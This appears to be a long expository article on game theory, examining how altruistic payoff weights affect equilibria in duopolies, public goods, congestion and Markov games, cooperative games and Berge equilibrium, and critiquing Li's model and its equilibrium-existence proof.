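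Suppose altruism lowers each firm's best response by 0.1. At the low-output equilibrium, each firm responds weakly to its rival, say by adding half a unit for each extra unit the rival produces. The firms' cuts then reinforce each other until both produce 0.2 less. At the high-output equilibrium, each firm responds strongly, say by adding one and a half units. If both produce 0.2 more than before, each wants to add 0.3 because of its rival's increase and subtract 0.1 because of altruism, for a net increase of 0.2. The new equilibrium is therefore 0.2 above the old one.

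Firms that adjust step by step from the old high output would never reach the new high-output equilibrium. Each would cut output by 0.1, then answer its rival's cut with a larger one, until both firms' output fell to the profitable equilibrium. The high-output equilibrium is a tipping point, below which output falls and above which it rises. When it moves from 3.9 to 13.4, firms can start with much higher output and still end up at the profitable equilibrium. The falling profit at the high-output equilibrium therefore hurts only firms that are somehow stuck there, and they would do better with a little mutual spite.

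### Public goods and rock-paper-scissors

In Milchtaich's public-good game, each member of a very large population has one unit of a private good and contributes any part of it. If the average contribution is y, everyone receives φ(y) of the public good. One person's gift is too small to change the average noticeably, so Milchtaich has altruists consider its marginal effect, φ′(y), which is the rate at which contributions add to the public good. They put a weight of 1 − r on their own payoff and r on the public good. Contributing a unit then costs them 1 − r and is worth r × φ′(y), and they are willing to contribute part of what they have when

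φ′(y) = (1 − r)/r

Raising r from 1/5 to 2/9 lowers the right-hand side from 4 to 3.5. If production is 5y − y², each contribution adds less than the one before, φ′(y) is 5 − 2y, and the average contribution rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If production is 3y + y², each contribution adds more, φ′(y) is 3 + 2y, and the average falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

The middle equilibrium is again a tipping point, and its fall is helpful. With 3y + y², everyone contributing everything and everyone contributing nothing are also equilibria. If the average contribution is slightly above the middle equilibrium, everyone wants to contribute more, and if it is slightly below, everyone wants to contribute less. With more altruism, an average just above 1/4 is enough for contributions to rise to the maximum, whereas before it had to be above 1/2.

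Milchtaich's third example is a version of rock-paper-scissors. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the column player's follow the same rule with the roles reversed:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| **B** | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| **C** | −1 | 3 | 0 |

For any common weight between −1 and 1/2, in the only equilibrium both players randomize over all three actions with the same probabilities. Altruism raises each player's expected material payoff, from about 0.411 at a weight of 0 to about 0.437 at a weight of 0.4.

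Suppose every payoff changes sign. Players who randomize must be indifferent between the three actions, and the change keeps them indifferent, so the equilibrium probabilities stay the same at every weight. The payoffs become negative, and each player's payoff falls from −0.411 to −0.437 as the weight rises from 0 to 0.4.

### Milchtaich's theorem

In all three examples, altruism helps at stable equilibria and hurts at unstable ones. Nash equilibrium only requires that the first player to switch strategy doesn't gain. Milchtaich's stability test has all the players switch one by one from a strategy y to another strategy x, and averages what each gains at the moment of switching. If this average is negative for every x close to y, y is stable. If it is positive for every such x, y is definitely unstable.

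In the duopoly with a price of 12 minus total output, suppose two selfish firms each raise output from 4 units to 5, one after the other. The first firm's move lowers its own profit from 16 to 15. The second firm's profit is then 12, and its own move lowers that to 10. The firms lose an average of 1.5 from their own moves. Other moves also cause an average loss, so producing 4 units each is stable.

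Milchtaich's theorem covers equilibria that shift continuously as the common weight rises. The social payoff rises if the equilibrium strategy is stable at every weight, and falls if the strategy is definitely unstable at every weight. If the strategy is only weakly stable, meaning that the average gain is never positive, the social payoff can't fall.

The core of the proof is short. Let y be the stable strategy when the weight is r, and x the stable strategy when it is s, which is slightly higher than r and below 1. As the players move from y to x one by one, let A be the average change in the mover's own payoff and F the average change in the social payoff. Because y is stable at weight r,

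(1 − r)A + rF < 0

Moving back from x to y reverses the signs of both averages. Because x is stable at weight s, that move must also be a loss on average, so

(1 − s)A + sF > 0

Dividing the first line by 1 − r and the second by 1 − s, then subtracting, gives

[s/(1 − s) − r/(1 − r)] × F > 0

The bracket is positive because s is greater than r, so F must be positive, and the social payoff is higher at x than at y. If both strategies are definitely unstable, both inequalities reverse and F is negative.

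The theorem doesn't rule out the problem with the computer programs, because it covers how a given equilibrium changes as the weight rises, whereas altruism in that game adds a new, worse equilibrium. Once Ann's and Bob's weights are above 1/3, both switching and both staying are stable, and the theorem doesn't determine which they will choose. Milchtaich also has only partial results for asymmetric games, such as the one where Bob takes advantage of Ann.

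Some equilibria are neither stable nor definitely unstable, and there altruism may help or hurt. In one game with four actions, each player's payoff falls until the weight reaches 0.584 and then rises. In another version of rock-paper-scissors, a natural process leads players to an equilibrium where altruism hurts. If a large population plays the game and actions that earn more than average become more common, the population settles at the mixed equilibrium from any starting point where all three actions are in use. Each player's material payoff there falls from about 0.069 at a weight of 0 to 0.038 at a weight of 0.4. A tipping point can't explain this fall, because the population moves toward the equilibrium rather than away from it.

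### How much altruism is enough

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) measure how much altruism would keep players at a socially best outcome. They add α times the social payoff to each player's own payoff. A game's selfishness level is the smallest α ≥ 0 at which some outcome with the highest social payoff is a pure Nash equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation has the highest total, 6. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 + 6α by cooperating and 5 + 5α by defecting. These are equal when α is 2, so the selfishness level is 2. A player's own payoff counts 1 + α times and the other player's α times, so the weight w is α/(1 + α). When α is 2, w is 2/3, the same threshold as before for cooperating with a cooperator.

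For a game with one best outcome, the selfishness level is a player's gain from leaving that outcome divided by the resulting fall in the total payoff. In this prisoner's dilemma, that is (5 − 3)/(6 − 5) = 2. When several deviations are possible, the level is the largest of their ratios. In the game where Bob takes advantage of Ann, the best outcome gives each player 7. Ann could gain 1 by leaving it, which would lower the total by 2, and Bob could gain 4, which would lower it by 3. The selfishness level is therefore 4/3, which corresponds to the weight of 4/7 found earlier.

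The amount of altruism needed can rise or fall as a group grows. In one public goods game, a central authority doubles all contributions and divides the result equally among all players. Apt and Schäfer's formula gives a required weight of 1/3 for four players and 0.49 for a hundred, because each contributor gets back less of their own money in a larger group. In their prisoner's dilemma for n players, each cooperator pays c to give b to every other player. The required weight is c/(b(n − 1)), which falls as the group grows because the same sacrifice helps more people.

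Altruism can bring players close to the best outcome even when a game's selfishness level is infinite. Apt and Schäfer find that Cournot competition has an infinite level, and say that altruism cannot achieve cooperation in such games. But in the duopoly with a price of 12 minus total output, a weight of 1/2 gives the firms 98 percent of the highest possible profit. The level is infinite only because the firms don't reach the exact maximum at any weight below 1.

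Apt and Schäfer also prove that if some best outcome is an equilibrium at one value of α, the same is true at every higher value. So more altruism of this kind never prevents players from settling on a best outcome, but it can add worse equilibria. The game with the computer programs has a selfishness level of 0 because selfish players already reach its best outcome, yet altruism can leave both players with the old program.

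### Traffic and shared costs

The price of anarchy measures how bad the worst equilibrium of a game can be. When players want to keep costs low, it is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Computer scientists often apply both measures to congestion games, in which players choose roads or other resources that become slower as more people use them.

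*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) gives a three-player example that can be described as a traffic problem. Each driver has a direct route, with one main road and one side road, and a detour that uses both of the other drivers' main roads and one of their side roads. A main road takes 1.5 minutes per car on it, and a side road takes 1 minute per car.

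If all three go direct, each needs 2.5 minutes. If all three take their detours, every main road has two cars and every side road one, so each driver needs 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 minutes. If one of them then switches to her direct route, she becomes the third car on the main road and the second on the side road, so she needs 4.5 + 2 = 6.5 minutes. She saves half a minute, but the other two lose a minute in total, because they lose 4 minutes on the roads she joins and gain 3 on the roads she leaves.

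Taking the direct route is a dominant strategy for selfish drivers, so they always reach the best outcome. Drivers who put a weight of 1/2 or more on each other's time are willing to stay on their detours, even though their trips take almost three times as long as necessary, because the first to switch would delay the others. All three would be better off if they switched together.

Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, found the largest possible price of anarchy when each delay increases in a straight line with the number of users. In terms of w, it is

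(5 + 4w)/(2 + w)

This rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for players with a weight of 1. At a weight of 1/2 it is 2.8, which the three drivers reach exactly, since 7/2.5 = 2.8.

When players share the cost of a facility equally, the worst case grows without limit as the weight w they place on others' costs approaches 1. Suppose ten people can use a facility that costs 20 or one that costs 1. If all ten use the expensive one, each pays 2. Anyone who moves to the cheap one alone saves 1 but raises the others' total cost by 2. With w = 1/2, the gain equals the weighted loss, so nobody has a reason to move, even though each would pay 0.10 if everyone moved. Chen and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy with n players can be as high as n/(1 − w).

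The best equilibrium improves with altruism in both kinds of game. The formulas from Caragiannis and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues give these limits on how many times the lowest possible cost the players may pay:

| Game | Equilibrium | w = 0 | w = 1/2 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, linear delays | worst | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Congestion, linear delays | best | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
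| Shared costs, ten players | worst | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| Shared costs, ten players | best | 2.93 | 1.96 | 1 |
| Congestion, each player picks one resource from the same list | worst | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

These numbers describe the worst game of each kind, so they don't show that altruism usually makes traffic worse. The last row covers problems such as dividing jobs among machines, where a player who moves affects only the users of two resources. There, even the worst equilibrium improves with more altruism, provided that nobody randomizes. If there are as many players as identical machines and each player picks a machine at random, the expected total cost is nearly twice the minimum when there are many machines. Chen and colleagues show that this is an equilibrium whatever the players' weights, because no player can do better by choosing a particular machine.

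Altruism can also leave a game without a pure Nash equilibrium, one in which no player randomizes. Congestion games with selfish players always have such an equilibrium, but Hoefer and Skopalik find in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* that those with altruists often don't. An equilibrium is still guaranteed if delays increase linearly with congestion.

### Altruism in Markov games

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* extends the weights to Markov games, where players act repeatedly in an environment that changes with their actions. Its players are computer programs that learn by trial and error. Each program maximizes the logarithm of its own expected long-run reward plus α times the logarithms of the others' rewards. The paper's two-player games also use logarithms.

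In the test game, CleanUp, seven players earn rewards only by picking apples. The apples stop growing if the river becomes too polluted, and a player can't pick apples while cleaning it. With the most successful learning method, players with an α of 0.7 collected the most apples. Those with an α of 0.2 did less well, which the paper attributes to their reluctance to clean the river. The fully altruistic players, with an α of 1, collected the fewest apples and also shared them least equally.

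Full altruism did even worse without the logarithms. When every player maximized the sum of all rewards, only two of the seven learned to pick apples, while the others cleaned the river or did nothing. The group collected about 40 apples per round by the end of training, compared with about 120 when every player maximized the sum of the rewards' logarithms.

According to the paper, a fully altruistic player has trouble learning which of its actions are useful because it receives a reward whenever anyone picks an apple, whether or not it helped. Players who share a goal may fail to find the best joint behaviour, so a bad equilibrium isn't needed to explain the result. The best α also depended on the learning method, and was 0.5 with a second, less reliable method.

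## Whether cooperative and non-cooperative games are special cases

Li's model includes cooperative and non-cooperative games as special cases only if a weight of 0 makes a game non-cooperative and a weight of 1 makes it cooperative. Li uses 1 for cooperative games because, in his view, their players care about the others in their coalition as much as about themselves. Most game theorists define cooperative games differently.

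### The weights in contract bridge

A four-player game has twelve weights, because each player has one for each of the other three. Under Li's formal definition, the game is non-cooperative when all twelve are 0 and cooperative when all twelve are 1, provided that the players also know this. His example of a game that is neither is contract bridge, where North and South play against East and West. He doesn't write out the weights, but he describes cooperation between partners and competition between partnerships, which suggests this matrix:

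| Weight given by | to North | to South | to East | to West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **South** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **East** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **West** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Putting −1 in place of each 0 would make the two sides hostile instead of indifferent.

In bridge, none of this changes how anyone plays. Partners share a score, and when North and South each win s points, East and West each lose s. A selfish North values this result at s. With the weights in the table she values it at 2s, and with a weight of −1 on each opponent she values it at 4s. Multiplying all her payoffs by 2 or 4 doesn't affect her choices. If all twelve weights were 1, every result would be worth s + s − s − s = 0 to her, and she would have no reason to try to win. The scoring of bridge determines who are partners and who are opponents, so selfish players will cooperate with their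 partners.

The matrix would matter in a card game where each player earned a dollar for every trick she took herself. A selfish North might play her king on a trick that South's queen was about to win. With the weights in the table, she would save the king for a later trick, because she values a dollar for South as much as a dollar for herself. So the matrix can describe players who act as a team even though their material payoffs are separate. It doesn't help with the hardest part of a bridge partnership, which is that the partners can't see each other's cards and have to share information through their bids and plays.

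### Binding agreements

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash 1951), which Li cites for the non-cooperative theory, assumes that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". Nash defined a cooperative game as one with players, strategies and "payoffs as usual", in which the players can also communicate and form coalitions that an umpire enforces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes non-cooperative games as those in which players cannot make binding agreements. None of these definitions mentions how the players feel about each other.

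Selfish players can therefore play a cooperative game. Suppose two of them face the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and can first sign a contract that fines a defector 3 points. Against a cooperator, a player then gets 5 − 3 = 2 points from defecting and 3 from cooperating. Against a defector, the player gets 1 − 3 = −2 from defecting and 0 from cooperating. Both players therefore cooperate, even though each puts a weight of 0 on the other's payoff. Both want to sign because the contract raises their payoffs from 1 to 3.

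People who care about each other can also be in a non-cooperative game. A prisoner's dilemma between two players with weights of 1/2, or even 1, is non-cooperative in Nash's sense if nobody can enforce an agreement between them. Attitudes and enforcement can be combined in any way:

| | Nobody enforces agreements | Someone enforces agreements |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights of 0** | two thieves dividing their loot | two companies with a contract |
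| **Positive weights** | two friends who have lost each other in a crowd | a married couple with a joint mortgage |

Changing Li's weights moves a game up or down in this table, while the two branches of game theory are the left and right columns. Games with weights between 0 and 1 are therefore not a third kind between the branches. Without binding agreements, they are ordinary non-cooperative games with transformed payoffs, so Li can apply Nash equilibrium to them.

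Li's definition also requires more information than Nash's. A weight of 1 is meaningful only if the players' payoffs are in the same unit, whereas Nash thought it "unnecessarily restrictive" to assume that payoffs in a cooperative game are comparable. An umpire can enforce an agreement between two people without knowing how to compare their gains.

Nash proposed to connect the two theories by writing the negotiation before a cooperative game as moves in a larger non-cooperative game, whose equilibrium would be the solution of the cooperative one. Economists call this project the Nash programme. It treats cooperative games as a special case of non-cooperative games by adding moves, without changing the players' payoffs.

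### Dividing a dollar among three people

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol can have a dollar if at least two of them agree on how to divide it. Serrano (2007) uses this three-player majority game as an example in *Cooperative Games*. Cooperative theory usually leaves out strategies and lists only what each coalition, or group of players, can secure for its members. Theorists then study how the players will divide what they have, or how they should.

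One answer is the core, the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on for all its members. If Ann, Bob and Carol get a third of a dollar each, Ann and Bob can leave Carol out and take 50 cents each. Carol can then offer Bob 60 cents and keep 40, and Ann can reply with a better offer to either of them. The bidding would end only if a division gave every pair at least a dollar. The three pairs would then total at least $3, which counts each player twice, so the players would need at least $1.50, and they have only $1. The core is therefore empty, which Serrano interprets as strong instability. If two players could secure only 60 cents and needed the third to get the full dollar, the core would include the equal split, which gives every pair about 67 cents.

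Another answer is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Imagine that the players enter a room in random order, and give each one the amount that her arrival adds to what the people in the room can secure. In the majority game, the first arrival adds nothing, the second adds a dollar and the third adds nothing. Each player is second in a third of the possible orders, so the Shapley value gives each a third of a dollar. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

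- It distributes everything the full group can secure.
- It gives equal amounts to players who contribute equally to every coalition.
- It gives nothing to a player who contributes nothing to any coalition.
- When two games are added together, it gives each player the sum of what she would get in each.

Serrano uses the Shapley value to measure power in a parliament of 100 seats. In one of his examples, two parties have 46 seats each, one has 5, and three have 1 each. Any two of the three largest parties can form a majority, and the single-seat parties never make a difference. This is the majority game again, so the party with 5 seats has a third of the power, the same as each party with 46.

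Suppose that Ann, Bob and Carol all give one another a weight of 1. Each of them values every division of the dollar at $1, because the shares always add up to $1. No coalition can improve on any division for its members, so every division is stable, whereas among selfish players none is. Li's "cooperative" weights therefore don't determine how the players divide the dollar, which is the question that the core and the Shapley value are meant to answer.

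Weights between 0 and 1 also do not lead gradually from one situation to the other. As in the dictator game, players with weights below 1 always want a larger share for themselves, so coalitions can break up any agreement at a weight of 0.99 just as they can at 0.

Before giving his formal definition, Li describes players in cooperative games as caring equally about others "in the coalition", but this doesn't fully avoid the problem. Suppose Ann and Bob give each other a weight of 1 and give Carol 0. They will take the dollar and leave Carol out, but they still won't care how they split it. If they have settled on 50 cents each, Ann will turn down an offer of 60 cents from Carol, because she would gain 10 cents and Bob would lose 50. Their coalition is now stable, but only because the modeller decided in advance that Ann and Bob would form one.

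The Nash programme can produce a division even when the players are selfish. Serrano describes a procedure by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in which a randomly chosen player proposes a division and the others must all accept it. In its simplest version, a proposer whose offer fails leaves with nothing, and the rest continue. If only Bob and Carol remain, whoever proposes can keep the whole dollar, since a refusal would leave the other alone with nothing. Each therefore expects 50 cents before they know who will propose. When all three are present, each responder can expect 50 cents from refusing, so the proposer must give away the entire dollar. Each player is a responder two-thirds of the time, so their average payoff is 2/3 × 50 cents, or a third of a dollar, which is their Shapley value.

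### What two selfish players can agree on

Non-cooperative games are exactly a special case of Li's model, because the transformed game is the material game when all weights are 0. When all weights are 1, every player's transformed payoff is the social payoff, so everyone has the same interest. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, call a game with identical payoffs a team game. Team games are also a special case of Li's model, but they are not what Nash meant by cooperative games.

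Team games resemble cooperative games in one respect. Two selfish players who can sign any contract and pay each other will choose the actions with the highest total payoff, because any other choice would leave them less money to share. Players with weights of 1 also want those actions. But the selfish players still have to agree on how to divide the money.

Kalai and Kalai show how they might do so with two hot-dog vendors. Ann earns $3 per customer and Bob earns $1. The airport has 80 customers a day and the beach has 200, and vendors in the same place split the customers equally. Their daily earnings, with Ann's first, are:

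| | Bob at the airport | Bob at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann at the airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Ann at the beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The beach is a dominant strategy for both, so without an agreement they earn $400 in total. They could earn $680 if Bob went to the airport, but he would want compensation.

To find the compensation, Kalai and Kalai start by giving each vendor $340, half of the highest total. They then adjust for bargaining strength by supposing that each vendor tries only to maximize their own earnings minus the other's. Ann can guarantee a lead of at least $200 by going to the beach, and Bob can hold her to $200 by going there too. Kalai and Kalai add half of this lead, $100, to Ann's share and subtract it from Bob's, which gives her $440 and him $240. To reach this split, Ann earns $600 at the beach and pays Bob $160 to sell his hot dogs at the airport.

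Kalai and Kalai call this solution the "coco" value, for cooperative-competitive. It adds the solution of the common-payoff part of the game, which is all that matters at a weight of 1, to the solution of the zero-sum part, which is all that matters at −1. Two selfish vendors who can make binding agreements therefore choose where to sell as if their weights were 1, and divide the money as if their weights were −1. If their weights were actually 1, they would still choose these locations, but they would not care how much one paid the other.

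The coco value requires both binding agreements and side payments. If the vendors could make agreements but not pay each other, under one standard bargaining solution they would toss a coin each day for the beach, which would earn Ann $420 and Bob $140 on average. With side payments, Kalai and Kalai find that the solutions proposed by Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten all give the coco value. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) develops a more general value that equals the coco value in two-player games.

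Capraro (2013), in *A Solution Concept for Games with Altruism and Cooperation*, objects that the coco value predicts that players will always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas only some experimental subjects do. This is a good reason not to use the coco value to predict how anonymous strangers will behave, but it assumes binding agreements, which such subjects usually can't make. Capraro's alternative doesn't need these agreements. Players forecast how the game would go if they formed various coalitions, then act on the most favourable forecast. The predicted rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the costs and benefits of cooperating.

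Some models combine cooperative and non-cooperative game theory, in the standard sense of those terms. In Brandenburger and Stuart's *Biform Games* (2004), businesses first make strategic moves on their own in a non-cooperative stage. A cooperative game then represents the resulting competition. A biform game has both parts even if every business cares only about its own profit.

### Hi-Lo and team reasoning

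Players with weights of 1 may also fail to reach the outcome they all want. In the Hi-Lo game, two players each choose High or Low and get nothing unless they match:

| | Bob chooses High | Bob chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both choosing High is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Low. Nearly everyone sees that they should choose High, but this is hard to derive from the usual assumptions. Ann should choose High if she thinks the probability that Bob will is at least 1/3. Bob's choice depends in the same way on what he expects Ann to do, so neither can decide without first assuming something about the other's choice.

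Caring about each other gives the players no new reason to choose High, because their interests are already identical. *Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) points out that weights of 1 turn the payoffs of 2 and 1 into 4 and 2, leaving both equilibria in place. Any common weight w above −1 multiplies every payoff by 1 + w, so Ann still needs the same probability of 1/3.

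Colman and colleagues say the same of a Stag Hunt in which mutual cooperation gives each player 9, mutual defection gives each 7, and a lone defector gets 8 while the cooperator gets 0. Weights of 1 leave both equilibria in place, but they make cooperation much less risky. A selfish player needs to be at least 7/8 sure that the other will cooperate. With weights of 1, each player's payoff becomes 18 for mutual cooperation, 14 for mutual defection and 8 otherwise, and a probability of 3/8 is enough. Altruism can therefore help with coordination when a failure to coordinate hurts one player more than the other, as it does in the Stag Hunt but not in Hi-Lo.

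Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed theories of team reasoning that change how players think instead of what they want. A team reasoner asks what "we" want and what her part is in achieving it, whereas an ordinary player asks what she wants and how to get it. The team reasoner looks for the combination of strategies with the highest total payoff and, if there is only one, plays her part in it. In Hi-Lo, that combination is both players choosing High, so she chooses High without first predicting what Bob will do and looking for her best response.

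A team reasoner also cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where mutual cooperation has the highest total. If the temptation payoff were 7 instead of 5, the highest total would be 7, reached only when one player cooperated and the other defected, and team reasoning would not determine which player should defect.

According to Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, choosing High is rational for a player who identifies with the group. A complete explanation therefore also has to cover when people identify with a group. Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, likewise propose only that people are sometimes motivated to maximize the group's payoff. Colman and colleagues mention an alternative explanation that drops the assumption that players see their choices as independent. If Ann expects Bob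 to choose whatever she chooses, she expects a payoff of 2 from High and 1 from Low.

Philosophers disagree about whether team reasoning is a kind of payoff transformation. Duijf constructed a transformation that leads players to the same choices as team reasoning. Colman's reply, *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation* (2024), proves that a simple transformation can reproduce the predictions of any theory of what players will do, for instance by giving each player 1 for doing what the theory predicts and 0 for anything else. Colman argues that matching the choices is not enough, because the transformation leaves out the switch from "I" to "we". He also objects that transforming payoffs makes no sense when they already represent everything the players want.

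This dispute matters less for models that put a fixed weight on each player's material payoff, because no such weight can single out High in Hi-Lo. Colman and colleagues suggest another way to bring individual and group behaviour under one theory, which is to treat ordinary reasoning as team reasoning in a team of one. Their approach suits bridge better than Li's matrix does, because two partners choosing between bidding systems already want the same thing but need a way to settle on the same system.

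### Berge equilibrium

In 1957, the French mathematician Claude Berge described another way to change the reasoning. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise her own payoff by changing her strategy. A Berge equilibrium instead requires that when any one player keeps to her strategy, the others can't raise her payoff by changing theirs.

Colman and colleagues prove that the Berge equilibria of a two-player game are the Nash equilibria of the same game with the players' payoffs swapped. Each player therefore acts as a pure altruist, whom Li's model can't describe exactly. Mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium in both the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, if Ann defects, Bob can raise her payoff from 1 to 5 by cooperating instead of defecting, so mutual defection isn't a Berge equilibrium. In Hi-Lo, swapping the payoffs changes nothing, so both of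 its equilibria are also Berge equilibria.

Pure altruists can also make each other worse off. If the rankings in one of the games that Colman and colleagues survey are read as points, each player starts with 3 points and can give up 2 so that the other gains 1. Selfish players keep their 3 points. In the only Berge equilibrium, both players give up 2 points and end up with 2 each. Players in Li's model would do this only if their weights were at least 2.

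With three or more players, a game may have no Berge equilibrium, because what is best for one player can conflict with what is best for another. Suppose Ann has one concert ticket to give to Bob or Carol. In a Berge equilibrium, each player's payoff must be as high as the others can make it, so Bob and Carol would both have to get the ticket. No Berge equilibrium exists, even if Ann decides at random. If Ann instead puts a weight of 1 on each of their payoffs, this problem does not arise, because she can give the ticket to either.

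Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) show in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* that this conflict causes trouble for anyone who designs rules for such players. In their model, a planner knows which outcomes she would want for any set of preferences but doesn't know the players' actual preferences. She designs a procedure in which players send messages that determine the outcome. The procedure succeeds if its equilibria lead to all the outcomes she wants and no others, whatever the players' preferences are.

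One rule she might want is the "king-maker" rule, where Ann names either Bob or Carol, and that person chooses the outcome. It should allow Bob's favourite and Carol's favourite. Suppose the three rank the outcomes a, b and c like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | a | c | b |
| **Bob** | a | b | c |
| **Carol** | b | c | a |

The procedure needs a Berge equilibrium that leads to b, Carol's favourite. In this equilibrium, the others can't do better for Ann than b, given her message. Since b is her worst outcome, that message must lead to b whatever the others do. The procedure also needs a Berge equilibrium that leads to a, Bob's favourite. By the same reasoning, Carol's message in that equilibrium must always lead to a. But if Ann and Carol both send these messages, the outcome has to be both a and b, which is impossible. So no procedure works here, although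 one does for selfish players.

Savva and colleagues prove a more general result for groups of any size whose members may rank the outcomes in any strict order. Suppose a rule never selects an outcome when everyone prefers another. If a procedure can implement that rule in Berge equilibrium, the rule always selects the same person's favourite outcome. They also prove that selfish players can implement every rule that Berge players can, and that with three or more players, selfish players can implement some rules that Berge players cannot. They call this loss the "altruism tax". It is smaller when preferences are restricted. For example, Berge players can implement the set of stable matchings in a marriage market where everyone considers staying single the worst outcome.

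The altruism tax need not arise when players put positive weights on one another's payoffs. Savva and colleagues distinguish altruism in how players choose strategies from altruism in their preferences, and note that studies of altruistic preferences have had mostly positive results. Kucuksenel, for instance, finds that greater altruism tends to bring the supply of a public good closer to the efficient level. A player who puts weights on others' payoffs can weigh Bob's loss against Carol's gain, whereas Berge equilibrium requires the others to do the best they can for Bob and for Carol at the same time.

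## Beliefs about other players' attitudes

To decide whether to cooperate, Ann often has to predict what Bob will do, and that depends on how much he cares about her. The thresholds for the prisoner's dilemma were based on the assumption that they know each other's weights. Li drops this assumption and gives each player a guess about the others' weights. Most economists instead give each player probabilities for the others' possible weights, which leads to different predictions.

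### Supposed weights and private games

The symbol v_k(i, j) denotes the weight that player k supposes player i puts on player j, which Li calls a "supposed relationship". Each player has one supposed weight in a two-player game and four in a three-player game. With three players, for example, Ann has beliefs about Bob's weights on her and on Carol, and about Carol's weights on her and on Bob.

A supposed payoff is what player i thinks an outcome is worth to someone. For herself she uses her real weights, so the result is her transformed payoff. For another player j she uses her supposed weights:

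m_j + Σ v_i(j, k) × m_k

where the sum runs over all players k other than j. Working this out for every player and every cell gives player i a complete payoff table of her own. She looks for a Nash equilibrium in this private version of the game and plays her part in it. The other players do the same with their own tables, which may differ from hers.

Li's example is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Ann and Bob each have a weight of 1/3, but each supposes that the other's is only 1/5. This is Ann's private game:

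| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 4, 3.6 | 1.67, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 1 | 1.33, 1.2 |

In this table, Bob does better by defecting whatever Ann does, so she expects him to defect. Her best response is to cooperate, which gives her a payoff of 1.67 instead of 1.33. Bob's private game is the same with the roles reversed, so he expects Ann to defect, and he cooperates too. Each gets 3 points, although each expected to get none.

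Li attributes the outcome to the players' altruism, but they also had to underestimate each other. If each supposed the other's weight to be 3/4 instead of 1/5, each would expect cooperation and respond by defecting, and they would get 1 point each. Ann's choice depends on both numbers:

| Ann's own weight | Supposes Bob's is at most 1/4 | Supposes Bob's is in between | Supposes Bob's is at least 2/3 |
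|---|---|---|---|
| **At most 1/4** | defects | defects | defects |
| **In between** | cooperates | depends on the equilibrium she expects | defects |
| **At least 2/3** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |

### Whether an equilibrium always exists

Li states as a theorem that every game in his model has a Nash equilibrium. In his proof, each player's private table has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. He combines Ann's strategy from an equilibrium of her table with Bob's from an equilibrium of his. He calls it "obvious" that the result is a Nash equilibrium, because no player has an incentive to change.

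His own example contradicts this. When both players cooperate, each has a transformed payoff of 4 and would get 5 by defecting. Ann's cooperation is a best response to the defection she expected, but a Nash equilibrium requires a best response to what Bob actually does.

Nash's theorem guarantees that the game with the players' real weights has a Nash equilibrium. Since 1/3 lies in the range where the prisoner's dilemma turns into Chicken, the game has one equilibrium where only Ann cooperates, one where only Bob does, and one where each cooperates with probability 1/4. But players who are wrong about each other's weights have no particular reason to end up at any of them.

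The proof can fail even when everyone's beliefs are correct. Suppose both weights are 1/2 and both players know this, so they have the same table. It has one equilibrium where only Ann cooperates and another where only Bob does. If Ann's strategy comes from the first and Bob's from the second, both cooperate, and each gets 4.5 but would get 5 by defecting. If Ann's comes from the second and Bob's from the first, both defect, and each gets 1.5 but would get 2.5 by cooperating. Taking both strategies from the same equilibrium repairs the proof for players with correct beliefs, but then the theorem is just Nash's. The problem also disappears when both weights are −1, because the transformed game is then a two-player zero-sum game, where combining strategies from different equilibria always gives another equilibrium.

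Hypergame theory, which Bennett introduced in 1977, studies players who see the same situation as different games. It has separate names for two kinds of equilibrium that Li confuses in his proof. *Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2012) defines a hyper Nash equilibrium as an outcome where each player's action belongs to some Nash equilibrium of her own private game. In a best response equilibrium, each player's action is the best one, by her own payoffs, against what the others actually do. Li's proof yields a hyper Nash equilibrium, but he claims a best response equilibrium. In his example, if nobody randomizes, mutual cooperation is the only hyper Nash equilibrium, while the best response equilibria are the two outcomes where exactly one player cooperates.

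A stricter requirement is that the same outcome be a Nash equilibrium in every player's private game. Trencsenyi (2025), in *Hypergame Rationalisability*, calls such an outcome a strong hypergame Nash equilibrium and the looser kind a weak one. With fixed weights, mutual cooperation in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game is a strong equilibrium only if the players' real weights and the weights they attribute to each other are all at least 2/3.

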